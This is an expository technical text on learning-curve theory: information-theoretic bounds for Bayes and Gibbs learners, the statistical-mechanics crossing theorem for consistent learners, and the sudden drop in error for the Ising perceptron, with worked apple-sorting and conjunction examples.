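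The bound is fairly tight for real-valued cutoffs, where d = 1 and m apples divide the cutoffs into m + 1 groups. For the first hundred apples, the bound is 3.3 mistakes, and the Gibbs learner makes 2.8 if sizes and cutoffs are uniform. For several standard classes, including linear threshold functions, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth constructed priors and input distributions for which even the Bayes learner makes about (d/2) ln(m/d) mistakes. Since log₂ is 1.44 times ln, no general bound of this form can be lower by more than a factor of 1.44.

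### Removing the logarithm

Dividing the total by m gives an error on the mth example of about (d/2m) log₂(m/d). The sharper bounds, d/m for the Bayes learner and 2d/m for the Gibbs learner, have no logarithm, but proving them requires a result from outside information theory. Haussler and colleagues take this result from Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, and remark that it is "not straightforward to prove".

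With real-valued cutoffs, for example, a cautious learner might reject every apple whose label is still in doubt. If we draw m random apples, hide the label of one at random, and show the learner the rest with their labels, it misjudges the hidden apple only if that apple is the smallest of the m that the machine accepts. The chance of this is at most 1/m, whatever the cutoff and the distribution of sizes.

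The one-inclusion graph algorithm extends this to any class of finite VC dimension. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the proof:

1. Take the m inputs and draw a point for every labelling of them that the class can produce. Join two points by an edge if their labellings differ on exactly one input.
2. Give each edge a direction so that no point has more than d outgoing edges. This is always possible if the VC dimension is d, and it is the difficult part of the proof.
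3. Hide one label. If the other m−1 labels leave two labellings possible, these differ only on the hidden input, so an edge joins them. Predict with the labelling that the edge points to.
4. The prediction is wrong only if the edge points away from the true labelling. At most d of the m inputs have such an edge, and each input is equally likely to be the hidden one, so the error is at most d/m.

This algorithm's error is at most d/m for every target, so its average error over any prior is also at most d/m. The Bayes learner can't do worse on average, so its error is at most d/m, and the Gibbs learner's error is at most 2d/m.

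The bound is tighter for simpler inputs, because d can be the VC dimension of the class on only the inputs that occur. A perceptron on 1,000-dimensional inputs has d = 1,000. If all its data lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, d falls to 10 and the bound for the Bayes learner is 10/m.

Haussler and colleagues conjectured that both bounds are twice as large as necessary. The worst cases they knew of had a Bayes error of about d/(2m), so they expected the true limits to be d/(2m) for Bayes and d/m for Gibbs. The examples in this report fit that conjecture. With uniform sizes and cutoffs, the Bayes learner's error on the mth apple is 1/(2(m+1)), and the replica constant for the perceptron is 0.44, a little below 0.5.

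The conjecture still appears to be open. *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan, 2001) proved that no algorithm can improve on the d/m guarantee by more than a factor that approaches 1. The halved bound therefore can't be proved by the same route, using an algorithm that works for every target and every source of inputs. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because such a guarantee must cover inputs whose distribution depends on the target, while the conjecture concerns a target drawn from a prior independently of the inputs, which could be easier.

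Li and colleagues' result concerns the hardest classes of a given dimension. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) found that for every class, even the easiest, some source of data forces an average error of at least roughly 0.18(d−1)/m. The worst-case error therefore scales as d/m for every class.

The logarithm remains for some kinds of posterior. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a learner that gives each rule a weight of prior × e^(−mε), where ε is the rule's true error. This is the high-temperature form from the perceptron calculation, with βα replaced by m/N. The learner never completely rules out an imperfect rule. The paper proves an error bound of order (d/m) log(m/d) for any prior and states that this rate is optimal in its setting.

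### When the prior is wrong

The usual objection to Bayesian analysis is that in practice nobody knows the distribution that targets come from. Haussler and colleagues answer it by drawing the targets from a distribution Q while the learner uses a different prior, P.

The averaging over two possible labels no longer works, because the posterior gives the wrong odds. Cruder comparisons still do. The Gibbs learner's chance of a mistake, 1−p, is at most −ln p, which is 0.69 times the information in bits. The Bayes learner can be wrong only if p is 1/2 or less, and the label then carries at least one bit. Adding these up over m examples gives

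- Bayes mistakes ≤ H_m(Q) + K_m
- Gibbs mistakes ≤ 0.69 × [H_m(Q) + K_m]

H_m(Q) is the entropy of the partition under the true distribution. K_m is the penalty for the wrong prior, the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between Q and P. Each target belongs to a group of rules, and K_m is the average over targets of the logarithm of the ratio of that group's weight under Q to its weight under P. The penalty is zero if the two distributions give every group the same weight.

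The penalty is often small. Suppose the true cutoff is always 4. Then H_m(Q) is zero and K_m is at most log₂(1/P), where P is the prior weight of that cutoff. With a prior weight of 1/11, the Bayes learner makes at most 3.5 mistakes in total and the Gibbs learner at most 2.4. With a prior weight of 1/1000, these bounds rise to 10 and 6.9. Each halving of the prior weight adds one mistake to the Bayes bound and 0.69 to the Gibbs bound. The Bayes learner can have the worse bound here because its vote is optimal only when the prior is right.

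These bounds can still be useless, because the prior P can give the target an extremely small weight. The VC dimension d still limits the error if P gives some weight to every labelling that the class can produce. The Gibbs learner's error after m examples is then at most about (d/m) ln(m/d), for any target and any distribution of inputs. The Bayes learner's bound is twice as large. For a finite class, the Gibbs bound is (ln|F| + 1)/m, which is 34% after ten apples.

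The proof starts with m + k inputs, of which m, chosen at random, have their labels revealed. A rule that is wrong on r of the inputs fits the revealed labels only if all r are among the other k inputs, which has probability at most (k/(m+k))^r. Summing these probabilities over all the labellings limits how many mistakes any rule that fits the revealed labels can make on the other k inputs. Dividing this limit by k bounds the rule's error on a new example, and the final step is to choose the k that minimizes the bound.

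Because this argument covers the worst survivor, it applies to every learner that fits the data, including the one that always picks the most probable rule. The Bayes learner needs the extra factor of two because its vote may not match any survivor. The vote is wrong only on inputs where at least half the posterior weight is wrong, so its error is at most twice the average error of a random survivor. For a guarantee this general, the constant in front of (d/m) ln(m/d) can't be lower than 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so a bound that allows for a very bad prior must include the logarithm.

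All of these results assume that some rule in the class is perfect. Without this assumption, a Bayesian learner's error may not approach that of the best available rule, even if the prior gives every rule a positive weight. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a problem in which the Bayesian classifier's error stays above the best rule's by a fixed amount, however large the sample. The paper contrasts this with a learner that picks a rule using an Occam's razor bound, which combines training error with a penalty for low prior weight. That learner's error does approach the best rule's.

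### Classes with infinite VC dimension

Some natural classes have no finite VC dimension. Suppose the packing machine accepts apples in any number of separate size bands. Rules with i bands have a VC dimension of 2i, so the VC dimension of the class of all such rules is infinite, and Sauer's lemma gives no limit. Neural networks of unlimited size have the same problem.

A prior can make such a class manageable. Split it into subclasses of increasing dimension d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and let the prior give them total weights a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. To describe a target's labels, we could first state which subclass it came from, and then describe the labels within that subclass. The entropy of the partition is therefore at most the entropy of the weights, H(a), plus the weighted average of the entropies within the subclasses. With a simple version of Sauer's lemma, this gives

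expected mistakes on the first m examples ≤ ½[H(a) + D log₂(m+1)]

where D = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … is what Haussler and colleagues call the effective VC dimension.

For the bands, suppose half the prior weight goes to rules with one band, a quarter to rules with two, an eighth to rules with three, and so on. Then D = 4 and H(a) = 2 bits. Over the first thousand apples, either learner makes at most 21 mistakes on average, and its error on the thousandth apple is at most 2.1%.

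So a learner can work with rules of unlimited complexity and still learn quickly if complex targets are rare enough. But if the prior weights fall only as 1/i², D is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. This also suggests that a network's parameter count can be a poor guide to how much data it needs. A network with a hundred thousand parameters may have a far smaller effective dimension if nearly all of its prior weight is on functions that a much smaller network could compute. However, D is an average over the learner's own prior, so a small value is reassuring only if the targets are as simple as that prior implies.

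## How did entropy and energy become a rigorous bound on every consistent learner?

The information bounds hold for any prior, but their general formulas fall steadily with m and can't predict a sudden drop in error. The physicists' calculations can, but many of them rely on replicas or approximations. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, a 1994 paper by Haussler, Kearns, Seung and Tishby, uses the physicists' entropy and energy to prove a bound on the error of every consistent learner, meaning any learner that picks a rule agreeing with all its examples. The bound needs no prior, but it requires a finite class of rules, and its simplest version also assumes that the class contains the target.

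### Shells of equal error

To remove the main source of slack in the cardinality bound, Haussler and colleagues sort the rules into shells and count each rule at its true error. Shell j contains the Q_j rules whose error is exactly ε_j. Each of them survives m examples with probability (1−ε_j)^m, so the shell has Q_j(1−ε_j)^m survivors on average. By the union bound, the probability that any rule with error ε_i or higher survives is at most

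Σ Q_j(1−ε_j)^m, summed over all shells with ε_j ≥ ε_i

If this sum is no more than δ, then with probability at least 1−δ every consistent rule has an error below ε_i.

In the apple problem with a true cutoff of 4, two cutoffs have an error of 10%, two have 20%, two have 30%, two have 40%, one has 50% and one has 60%. After twenty apples, the expected number of surviving cutoffs with an error of 20% or more is 0.025, so we can be at least 95% confident that no surviving cutoff has an error above 10%.

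| Apples seen (m) | Cardinality bound, 95% confidence | Shell bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 100% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 30% |
| 20 | 27% | 10% |
| 40 | 13% | 0% |

The shell bound reaches zero at 36 apples. The cardinality bound takes 54 apples to fall below 10%, the smallest error that a wrong cutoff can have. But to count the rules in each shell, we needed to know the true cutoff and the frequency of each grade, which the cardinality bound doesn't require.

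The bound is still somewhat loose because the union bound ignores overlaps. Two rules that nearly always agree tend to fit the same samples, yet the sum counts them as separate risks. Haussler and colleagues think this matters little in their finite examples, but for an infinite class the sum can be infinite.

### Choosing the scale

The shell sum is hard to interpret for a large class. To simplify it, Haussler and colleagues consider a sequence of classes, one for each N, in which class N has at most 2^N rules. Each class has its own fixed target and input distribution. They then write each term of the sum as an exponential:

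Q_j(1−ε_j)^m = exp[ln Q_j + m ln(1−ε_j)]

The first part of the exponent is positive and grows with the number of rules in the shell. The second part is negative and becomes more negative as the number of examples grows. The bound is useless if the first part is always much larger in size, and close to zero if the second part is. The interesting sample sizes are the ones where the two parts are comparable in size.

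The scaling function t(N) sets the unit for measuring those sample sizes, so α = m/t(N). For a perceptron, t(N) is N. Other classes need a different scale, such as log₂N in an example below.

The entropy bound s(ε) is any continuous function that satisfies ln Q_j ≤ t(N)s(ε_j) for every shell once N is large enough. It can overestimate the number of rules, but a smaller s gives a better result. Each term of the sum is then at most

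exp{t(N)[s(ε_j) + α ln(1−ε_j)]}

The energy is −α ln(1−ε). Where it exceeds the entropy, the term shrinks exponentially as t(N) grows.

The theory does not supply the scale t(N) or the entropy bound s(ε). Haussler and colleagues compare this to VC theory, which takes the VC dimension as given, and acknowledge that finding a good scale and bound may take considerable work.

### The crossing theorem

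Suppose we plot the entropy s(ε) and the energy −α ln(1−ε) on the same graph. The energy is zero at ε = 0 and rises with ε. Let ε* be the largest error at which the entropy is at least as high as the energy. This is usually the rightmost point where the curves cross. If the entropy is higher everywhere, ε* is 1 and the bound is useless.

The theorem states that when m and N grow with α fixed, the probability that every consistent rule has an error of at most ε* + τ approaches 1. Here τ can be any positive number, however small. The proof has four steps:

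1. At every error above ε* + τ, the energy is higher than the entropy. Both curves are continuous, so the gap between them is never smaller than some positive number Δ.
2. Each shell in this range therefore contributes at most e^(−t(N)Δ) to the sum.
3. With r(N) shells, the whole sum is at most r(N)e^(−t(N)Δ). This approaches zero if the number of shells grows more slowly than any exponential in t(N).
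4. By the union bound, the probability that any rule in this range survives also approaches zero.

If a class has too many shells for step 3, we can merge neighbouring shells and treat every rule in a merged shell as having that shell's lowest error.

### Smooth, sudden and stepwise curves

Any class of 2^N rules has a flat entropy bound of s(ε) = ln 2, or about 0.69, on the scale t(N) = N. The energy is approximately αε when ε is small, so the two cross at ε ≈ 0.69/α, which is the cardinality bound again. Any improvement on it has to come from the shape of the entropy curve.

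We can see how the shape matters by working out when the rules at each error disappear. Setting the entropy equal to the energy and solving for α gives

α = s(ε) / [−ln(1−ε)]

Beyond this value, no rules with error ε should be left. The bound at any sample size is the highest error at which some rules are left.

For example, suppose N = 1,000, t(N) = N, and all the wrong rules have one of three errors:

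| Error | Entropy s | Number of rules | Examples needed to eliminate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.50 | about 10^217 | 979 |
| 20% | 0.15 | about 10^65 | 672 |
| 5% | 0.10 | about 10^43 | 1,950 |

The bound stays at 40% for the first 979 examples, then drops to 5%, and reaches zero at 1,950. It never stops at 20%, because the examples eliminate the rules with 20% error before those with 40% error. At 979 examples, the expected number of surviving 20% rules is about 10^(−30). Haussler and colleagues call this effect shadowing. If the 20% rules had an entropy of 0.30, they would last for 1,344 examples, and the curve would have an extra step at 20%.

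The error bound falls smoothly when better rules always take longer to eliminate than worse ones. It drops suddenly when the next-best rules disappear no later than the worst ones. Haussler and colleagues draw several entropy curves to illustrate this:

- A single peak can give a slow decline followed by a drop to zero. This happens if very few rules are almost right, so that the entropy near ε = 0 is below the energy once the crossing has passed the peak. A perceptron with ±1 weights has a curve of this kind.
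- A single peak can also give a drop to a smaller, nonzero error if enough rules are almost right. The bound then falls gradually again. For instance, if s(ε) is √ε near zero, the bound eventually falls as 1/α².
- Two peaks can give two drops, with a slow decline between them.
- Three peaks can give much the same learning curve as two, if the middle peak is low enough for the right-hand peak to shadow it.

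These curves all show an upper bound on error. A sudden drop in the bound proves that every consistent learner's error is low by that sample size, but not that any particular learner's error drops suddenly.

### One class with two very different curves

Haussler and colleagues analyze a class of rules called monotone conjunctions. Each input has N features, each present independently with probability 1/2. Each rule has a list of required features and accepts an input if all of them are present. There are 2^N possible lists, including the empty list, whose rule accepts every input. The class also includes a rule that rejects every input.

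Suppose first that the target accepts everything. A rule that requires i features accepts an input with probability 2^(−i), so its error is 1 − 2^(−i). There are at most N^i such rules. On the scale t(N) = log₂N, the logarithm of this number is i ln 2, which equals −ln(1−ε). The entropy bound is therefore

s(ε) = −ln(1−ε)

The entropy equals the energy at α = 1. When α is below 1, the entropy is higher at every positive error, and the error bound is 100%. When α is above 1, the energy is higher, and the bound is zero. The transition is at m = log₂N, which is ten examples if N = 1,024.

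We can check this without the theorem. Since the target accepts every input, each example eliminates every rule that requires a feature the example lacks. On average, an example lacks half of the features that could still be required, so ten examples reduce 1,024 such features to about one.

Haussler and colleagues write that all their examples easily meet the theorem's condition on the number of shells. This one doesn't, because N shells are too many on a scale of log₂N. Step 3 of the proof works only for α above 2. Fortunately, we can calculate the shell sum exactly. The expected number of wrong rules that survive is

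(1 + 2^(−m))^N − 1

For N = 1,024, this is 1.7 after ten examples and 0.03 after fifteen. So the transition is at about ten examples, as claimed, and fifteen are enough for 97% confidence that only the target is left.

The cardinality bound is far weaker. Every wrong rule has an error of at least 50%, so the bound implies perfect learning once it falls below 50%. This takes about 1,420 examples with ln|F|/m as the bound. Using (1−ε)^m instead of the approximation e^(−εm) reduces the number only to a little over 1,024.

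Now suppose that the target rejects everything. A rule that requires i features is wrong whenever it accepts, so its error is 2^(−i). The entropy bound on the same scale is s(ε) = −ln ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. There are a great many rules that are almost right, and they take a long time to eliminate. The crossing satisfies

−ln ε = −α ln(1−ε)

and for large α the error bound is of order (ln α)/α. With 1,024 features, it is 50% after ten examples, 17% after 100 and 3.3% after 1,000. There is no sudden drop.

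After fifteen examples, the learner has probably found the target if the target accepts everything. If the target instead rejects everything, about 7,000 of the rules that require two features should still fit the examples, and each has an error of 25%. The cardinality bound and the VC dimension are the same in both cases because the class and the inputs are the same.

However, the slow decline describes the worst consistent learner. A rule drawn at random from this class requires about 512 features and rejects almost everything. If the target also rejects everything, a Gibbs learner with equal prior weights has an average error of about 10^(−128) before it sees any data. A learner that always picks the shortest consistent list would do much worse, and a bound on every consistent learner has to hold for both.

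### How tight is the theorem?

The theorem uses only a problem's scale and entropy bound. A second theorem shows that no proof using only this information could improve the result much. For any continuous entropy curve that is zero at ε = 0 and ε = 50% and stays below the maximum of one bit per unit of N, Haussler and colleagues construct a problem in which there is a reasonable chance that some consistent rule has an error close to the bound.

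The problem has 2^N equally likely inputs, and the target outputs 0 on all of them. For each error level ε, the rule class includes e^(Ns(ε)) rules defined using a block that contains a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Outside the block, these rules output 0. Inside it, each rule is a different parity function and outputs 1 on half of the inputs, so its overall error is ε.

Only examples inside the block can eliminate these rules. About 2εαN of the αN examples fall there, and each eliminates roughly half of the rules that are left. Eliminating all e^(Ns) rules takes about Ns/ln 2 such examples. With fewer, there is at least some constant probability that a rule survives, however large N is. An error of ε therefore remains possible as long as

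s(ε) > 1.39αε

The upper bound has −α ln(1−ε) on the right-hand side instead. The two expressions are equal at ε = 50%. When ε is small, they differ by a factor of 1.39, so the rules in this construction last for at least 72% of the examples that the upper bound allows. The worst consistent rule's error therefore does show sudden drops and shadowing for some problems.

The remaining gap exists because the average number of surviving rules is higher than the number for a typical dataset. In rare datasets, unusually few examples fall in the block and many more rules survive, which raises the average. The same effect makes the annealed approximation too pessimistic.

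*Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* (Langford and McAllester, 2004) closed the gap with a different construction. Each input is a string of bits, one for each rule, and each rule outputs its own bit. The bits disagree with the correct label independently of one another, at whatever rates the entropy curve requires. The rules' training errors are then independent, and the upper bound is exact in the limit. The paper also allows for rules with some training error.

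These results show that the theorem gives the best bound possible from the entropy curve alone, though it isn't necessarily tight for every problem. A proof that also uses information about which rules tend to survive together can show that a smaller sample is enough, and for some classes the difference may be large.

### Why an average is enough

The crossing theorem uses an average over datasets, as the annealed approximation does, but only to show that the expected number of surviving high-error rules is small. If the expected number of surviving rules with an error above 10% is 0.01, the probability that any such rule survives is at most 1%. Rare datasets can inflate the average, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

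So there is no need to calculate ⟨ln Z⟩ or use replicas. Engel, Van den Broeck and Fink had used the replica method to calculate the largest error in the version space, the quantity the theorem bounds. Haussler and colleagues accept that the method gives exact results when used correctly, but they avoided it because its exchange of limits had no rigorous justification.

The expression s(ε) + α ln(1−ε) is the scaled logarithm of the expected number of survivors with error ε. The physicists find the error that maximizes it, which is the Gibbs learner's likely error. The theorem instead takes as its bound the highest error at which the expression is at least zero, because there should be no survivors beyond it. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) explains both approaches for perceptrons.

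The worst consistent rule can have a much larger error than a typical one. In the example with three error levels, about 3 × 10^17 rules with a 40% error should remain consistent with 900 examples, along with about 2 × 10^23 rules with a 5% error. The bound is still 40%, but a consistent rule drawn at random almost certainly has an error of 5%. By this estimate, the Gibbs learner's error drops to 5% at about 871 examples, while the worst consistent rule's error drops to 5% at 979.

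### Why this does not contradict VC theory

Sudden drops in error are compatible with VC theory because a VC bound is only an upper limit. Martin and Mahoney note in a footnote that a smooth upper bound on a quantity doesn't imply that the quantity is smooth.

Haussler and colleagues argue that replacing the VC dimension with a number that depends on the input distribution can't explain sudden drops in error, because the power law stays the same. Tracking error shells can also change the learning curve's shape. *Examples of Learning Curves from a Modified VC-formalism* adds these shells to the VC argument. Crude estimates of their sizes then give either the usual VC bound or the statistical-mechanics bound with its phase transitions, so the two can be special cases of one theory. Kowalczyk and Ferra, in *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate*, used a related approach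 for a multilayer network with a particular kind of input distribution. The VC bound was trivial on the scale they used, but the network's true worst-case curve fell as 1/α.

The (ln α)/α bound for conjunctions is also compatible with the fact that error eventually falls exponentially for every finite class. If the target rejects every input, the rule that requires all 1,024 features is wrong on one input in 2^1024, so the exponential stage begins only after roughly 2^1024 examples.

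Langford and McAllester argue that a limit in which the class grows with the dataset is closer to practice than one in which it stays fixed, because people tend to use larger models when they have more data. For example, the size of a decision tree is generally proportional to the amount of training data.

The learning curve's shape can depend on the target even when the class stays fixed. Hanneke and Xu classify the possible rates target by target. Suppose apple grades and the cutoff can each be any positive whole number. If the machine has a cutoff, every consistent learner's error eventually falls exponentially. But if the machine rejects every apple, the data never rule out all the higher cutoffs, and for some distributions of grades the worst consistent learner's error falls only as 1/m.

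### What the theory needs to know

Haussler and colleagues describe their theory as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". To calculate s(ε), we need the distribution of inputs, and often the target as well. Someone training a model on real data usually knows neither. With the conjunctions, for example, we would have to know the target already to tell whether a learner needed fifteen examples or thousands.

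They asked whether s(ε) could be estimated from data. Langford and McAllester found a way to do this with the histogram of training errors, which shows how many rules in the class make each number of mistakes on the training set. Suppose one rule has a training error of zero, all the others have 50%, and the sample is large enough for every rule's true error to be within 20 percentage points of its training error. The other rules then have true errors of at least 30%, and rules that bad are very unlikely to make no mistakes on a large sample. We can therefore expect the rule with no training errors to have a true error close to zero, not merely below 20%.

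A bound based on the histogram of training errors provably holds with high confidence. It is looser than a bound based on the true errors, because chance spreads the training errors out and gives some mediocre rules low training error. If the logarithm of the number of rules in the class grows in proportion to the sample size m, the bound stays looser even with unlimited data.

The histogram is also hard to calculate, because it covers every rule in an exponentially large class. Langford found an efficient method for small decision trees. For other classes, Langford and McAllester suggested estimating the counts by random sampling. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) similarly estimates how many networks with binary weights have each combination of training and test accuracy.

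Haussler and colleagues also apply the method to a problem without yes/no labels, in which a source sends noisy copies of a hidden string of N binary digits, flipping each digit with probability p. The learner picks the string that makes the copies most likely, which amounts to a majority vote on each digit. The number of copies needed again scales with log N, and the learner's choice changes suddenly to the correct string. If N = 1,024 and p = 25%, the Chernoff bound on the chance of a wrong majority shows that about 48 copies are enough to bring the expected number of wrong digits below one. The number needed grows without limit as p approaches 50%, because at 50% the copies carry no information.

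Haussler and colleagues call the restriction to finite classes the most glaring weakness of the theory. They extend it to noisy labels and unreachable targets by changing the energy, and they sketch a way to approximate an infinite class with a finite one. Langford and McAllester add that a computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits, so in practice a class with continuous parameters is finite. For ten parameters, 1,000 examples, zero training error and 90% confidence, their formulas give an error of at most 20% with 32 bits per parameter and 5.6% with 8 bits. The VC formula they use for comparison gives 24%, but it is a general-purpose version that isn't tightened for zero training error.

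## Why can the error drop suddenly to zero?

The standard example of a sudden drop is a perceptron whose weights are each either +1 or −1. Physicists call it the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnetism in which every atom points up or down. When it learns from a teacher of the same kind, its error stays far above zero until it has seen about 1.25 examples per weight, then suddenly falls to zero. This happens because very few rules are almost right, and the examples eliminate those before they eliminate all the bad ones.

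### Counting rules by their distance from the teacher

Suppose a student differs from the teacher in j of its N weights. Its overlap with the teacher is R = 1 − 2j/N, because each matching weight adds 1/N and each mismatch subtracts 1/N. If all input directions are equally likely, R also equals cos(πε), as for any perceptron. Combining the two gives the fraction of mismatched weights as a function of the error:

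j/N = sin²(πε/2)

The number of students with j mismatches is C(N,j), which is at most e^(NH(j/N)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the binary entropy in natural logarithms. The entropy bound is therefore

s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2))

Haussler and colleagues put this into their crossing theorem, with N as the scale. Rules with error ε should all be gone once α exceeds s(ε)/[−ln(1−ε)]:

| Error | Entropy s | Examples per weight needed to eliminate these rules |
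|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.645 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 0.509 | 1.43 |
| 25% | 0.416 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 0.315 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 0.115 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 0.037 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.23 |

The largest value in the last column is 1.448, at an error just above 25%. As α rises from 1 to 1.448, the error bound falls gradually from 50% to about 25%. By then the data have eliminated every rule with a lower error except the teacher, so the bound drops to zero. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida had found the same critical value earlier, and the theorem adds a bound on the error at every α below it.

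With 1,000 weights and 1,200 examples, for instance, we expect roughly 10^35 wrong rules to survive. Nearly all of them have an error of about 30%, and almost certainly none has an error below 12% or above 43%. Haussler and colleagues describe these rules as lying in an annulus, a ring with the teacher alone at its centre.

The N rules closest to the teacher each differ from it in one weight and have an error of about 0.64/√N, which is 2% when N = 1,000. After 1,000 examples, the expected number of these rules still in the version space is about 0.0000015.

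The cardinality bound does not capture this because it treats every rule as if it were one of these near misses. To guarantee perfect learning, the bound has to fall below 0.64/√N, which takes about 1.1 N^(3/2) examples. For 1,000 weights that is about 34,000 examples, whereas the crossing theorem needs only 1,448. The VC bound also needs on the order of N^(3/2) examples.

### Why continuous weights behave differently

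For the Ising perceptron, the entropy near ε = 0 is of order ε² ln(1/ε), which is much smaller than the energy, about αε. Nearly correct students together therefore always have less posterior weight than the exact teacher. The teacher has a fixed prior weight of 2^(−N), and no amount of data can eliminate it. The posterior can therefore concentrate either on the teacher or on the many rules with substantially larger error. The error drops suddenly to zero when the total weight of those rules falls below the teacher's.

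If the weights are continuous, the exact teacher has zero volume, so a random student can only be close to it. The entropy falls without limit as ε approaches zero, so zero error is never the best compromise. For the ordinary perceptron, the error decreases smoothly as α grows.

With continuous weights, the error can still drop suddenly, but not to zero. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, studied a perceptron whose output switches repeatedly between yes and no as the weighted sum of its inputs rises. The drop comes entirely from this switching, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum device. If the output switches often enough, a student only slightly aligned with the teacher does hardly better than chance. At one such frequency, the error calculated with the replica method falls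 from 49.999% just below α = 3.21 to 19% just above it.

After that the error falls smoothly again, eventually as about 0.625/α, the same as for a Gibbs learner with an ordinary continuous perceptron. The formula that Benatti and colleagues maximise contains the term ½ ln(1−r), where r is the overlap with the teacher. This term goes to minus infinity as r approaches 1, which rules out a jump to perfect learning.

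### Where the drop really happens

The value 1.448 is an upper limit on the true threshold, because it comes from the average number of survivors, which rare datasets inflate. The lower limit is α = 1. Perfect generalisation is impossible below it, because specifying N binary weights takes N bits and each yes/no label carries at most one bit.

The replica method puts the actual transition between these limits. Some sources quote 1.249, while Haussler and colleagues quote 1.245 and add that the prediction is consistent with computer experiments. Those experiments checked every possible student for networks of up to 32 weights, which is about 4 billion students at the largest size. At the transition the labels have supplied all N bits, an average of about 0.8 bits per label.

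These checks were not a proof, and 32 weights is far from the thermodynamic limit. Jean Barbier and four colleagues proved the result in 2017, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Their proof covers models whose output is a known, possibly noisy function of one weighted sum of random inputs, and it assumes the learner knows the prior that the teacher's weights came from.

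Their main theorem gives the free entropy, (1/N) ln Z, which is the free energy with its sign reversed and the temperature divided out. As m and N grow, it converges to

max over q of min over r of [ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2]

Here q is the overlap between the teacher and a student drawn from the posterior. The other two functions describe problems with a single unknown number:

- ψ(r) is the free entropy of guessing one weight from a noisy reading of it, where r sets the strength of the signal.
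- Ψ(q) is the free entropy of the label on one example when the learner knows part of the weighted sum. The known part accounts for a share q of its variance.

A problem with any number of weights therefore reduces to two problems that each involve one number. The overlap q* that gives the maximum also determines the errors. For a perceptron, the Gibbs learner's error is arccos(q*)/π, and the Bayes learner's error, the lowest possible, is arccos(√q*)/π. Both agree with the replica results.

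For ±1 weights, q* jumps to 1 at α ≈ 1.249, but the best possible error decreases smoothly if the weights are either zero or drawn from a normal distribution. The formula is a theorem, but Barbier and colleagues located the jump by evaluating the formula numerically, without a formal bound on the rounding errors.

### How the proof avoids replicas

The proof uses adaptive interpolation, which gradually changes the hard problem into the two easy ones while tracking the free entropy.

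1. Define a family of problems with a dial t that runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the learner has the original examples. As t rises, the labels depend less on the teacher's weights and more on separate random numbers, which the learner partly knows. In exchange, the learner gets an increasingly clear noisy reading of each weight.
2. At t = 1, every weight and every label is a separate one-number problem. The free entropy is then just the sum of ψ and αΨ.
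3. Calculate how fast the free entropy changes as the dial turns. Part of the answer supplies the missing −rq/2. The rest is an unwanted remainder, which depends on how far the overlap between a random student and the teacher is from a chosen value q(t).
4. Show that this overlap hardly fluctuates. To do this, Barbier and colleagues give the learner a tiny amount of extra information about the weights. It is enough to pin down the overlap but too little to affect the final formula.
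5. Set q(t) equal to the average overlap at each t, which makes the remainder vanish. The average overlap depends on the path taken so far, so finding q(t) means solving a differential equation.
6. Choose the strength of the weight readings in two different ways. One choice shows that the free entropy is at least the value in the formula, and the other shows that it is at most that value.

Step 5 makes the method adaptive, whereas older interpolation proofs fixed the path in advance. The proof never takes the number of students to zero, so it avoids the doubtful step of the replica method. However, it relies on the teacher being statistically equivalent to another draw from the posterior. If the learner has the wrong prior, this equivalence is lost and the formula does not hold.

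### What the data determine and what an algorithm can find

Above α ≈ 1.249, the data almost certainly leave only one consistent rule. A learner could find it by checking all 2^N rules, but with N = 1,000 weights there are about 10^301. Whether any fast algorithm can find it is a separate question.

The best candidate is approximate message passing. For each weight, the algorithm keeps a running estimate between −1 and +1, which represents its current guess at the weight's average over the posterior. In each round it does the following:

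1. It uses the estimates to predict the weighted sum for every training example, along with the uncertainty.
2. It compares these predictions with the labels to see which way each sum should move.
3. It adds up the evidence from all examples to update each weight. It also subtracts a correction so that an estimate doesn't count its own earlier influence as new evidence.

A round takes on the order of mN operations, or about 1.5 million for 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples. For large N, a pair of equations called state evolution gives the algorithm's overlap with the teacher after each round, so researchers can predict its performance exactly.

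The algorithm can stop only at an overlap q where the function in Barbier and colleagues' formula is flat. When α is between about 1.249 and 1.493, that function has two peaks. The higher one, at q = 1, corresponds to the teacher. The algorithm starts at q = 0, with no information about the teacher, and stops at the lower peak, which is nearer. At α ≈ 1.493 the lower peak disappears, and the algorithm then reaches q = 1.

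| Threshold for the Ising perceptron | Examples per weight | Examples for 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect generalisation is impossible below this | 1 | 1,000 |
| The data determine the teacher | 1.249 | 1,249 |
| The crossing theorem guarantees it | 1.448 | 1,448 |
| Message passing finds the teacher | 1.493 | 1,493 |
| The cardinality bound guarantees zero error | 1.1√N | 34,000 |

Barbier and colleagues call the interval from 1.249 to 1.493 the hard phase, and the crossing theorem applies in part of it. With 1,470 examples, every learner that finds a consistent rule has almost certainly found the teacher. But nobody knows a fast way to find a consistent rule, so a bound on every consistent learner can be of little practical help here.

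Researchers took a long time to understand what the second threshold meant. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) traces the message-passing equations for this perceptron to 1989 and the two transitions to the early 1990s. According to Barbier and colleagues, one of those early papers gave the value 1.493 without an algorithmic or physical interpretation. In another, researchers speculated that Gibbs-sampling algorithms would fail below α = 1.628.

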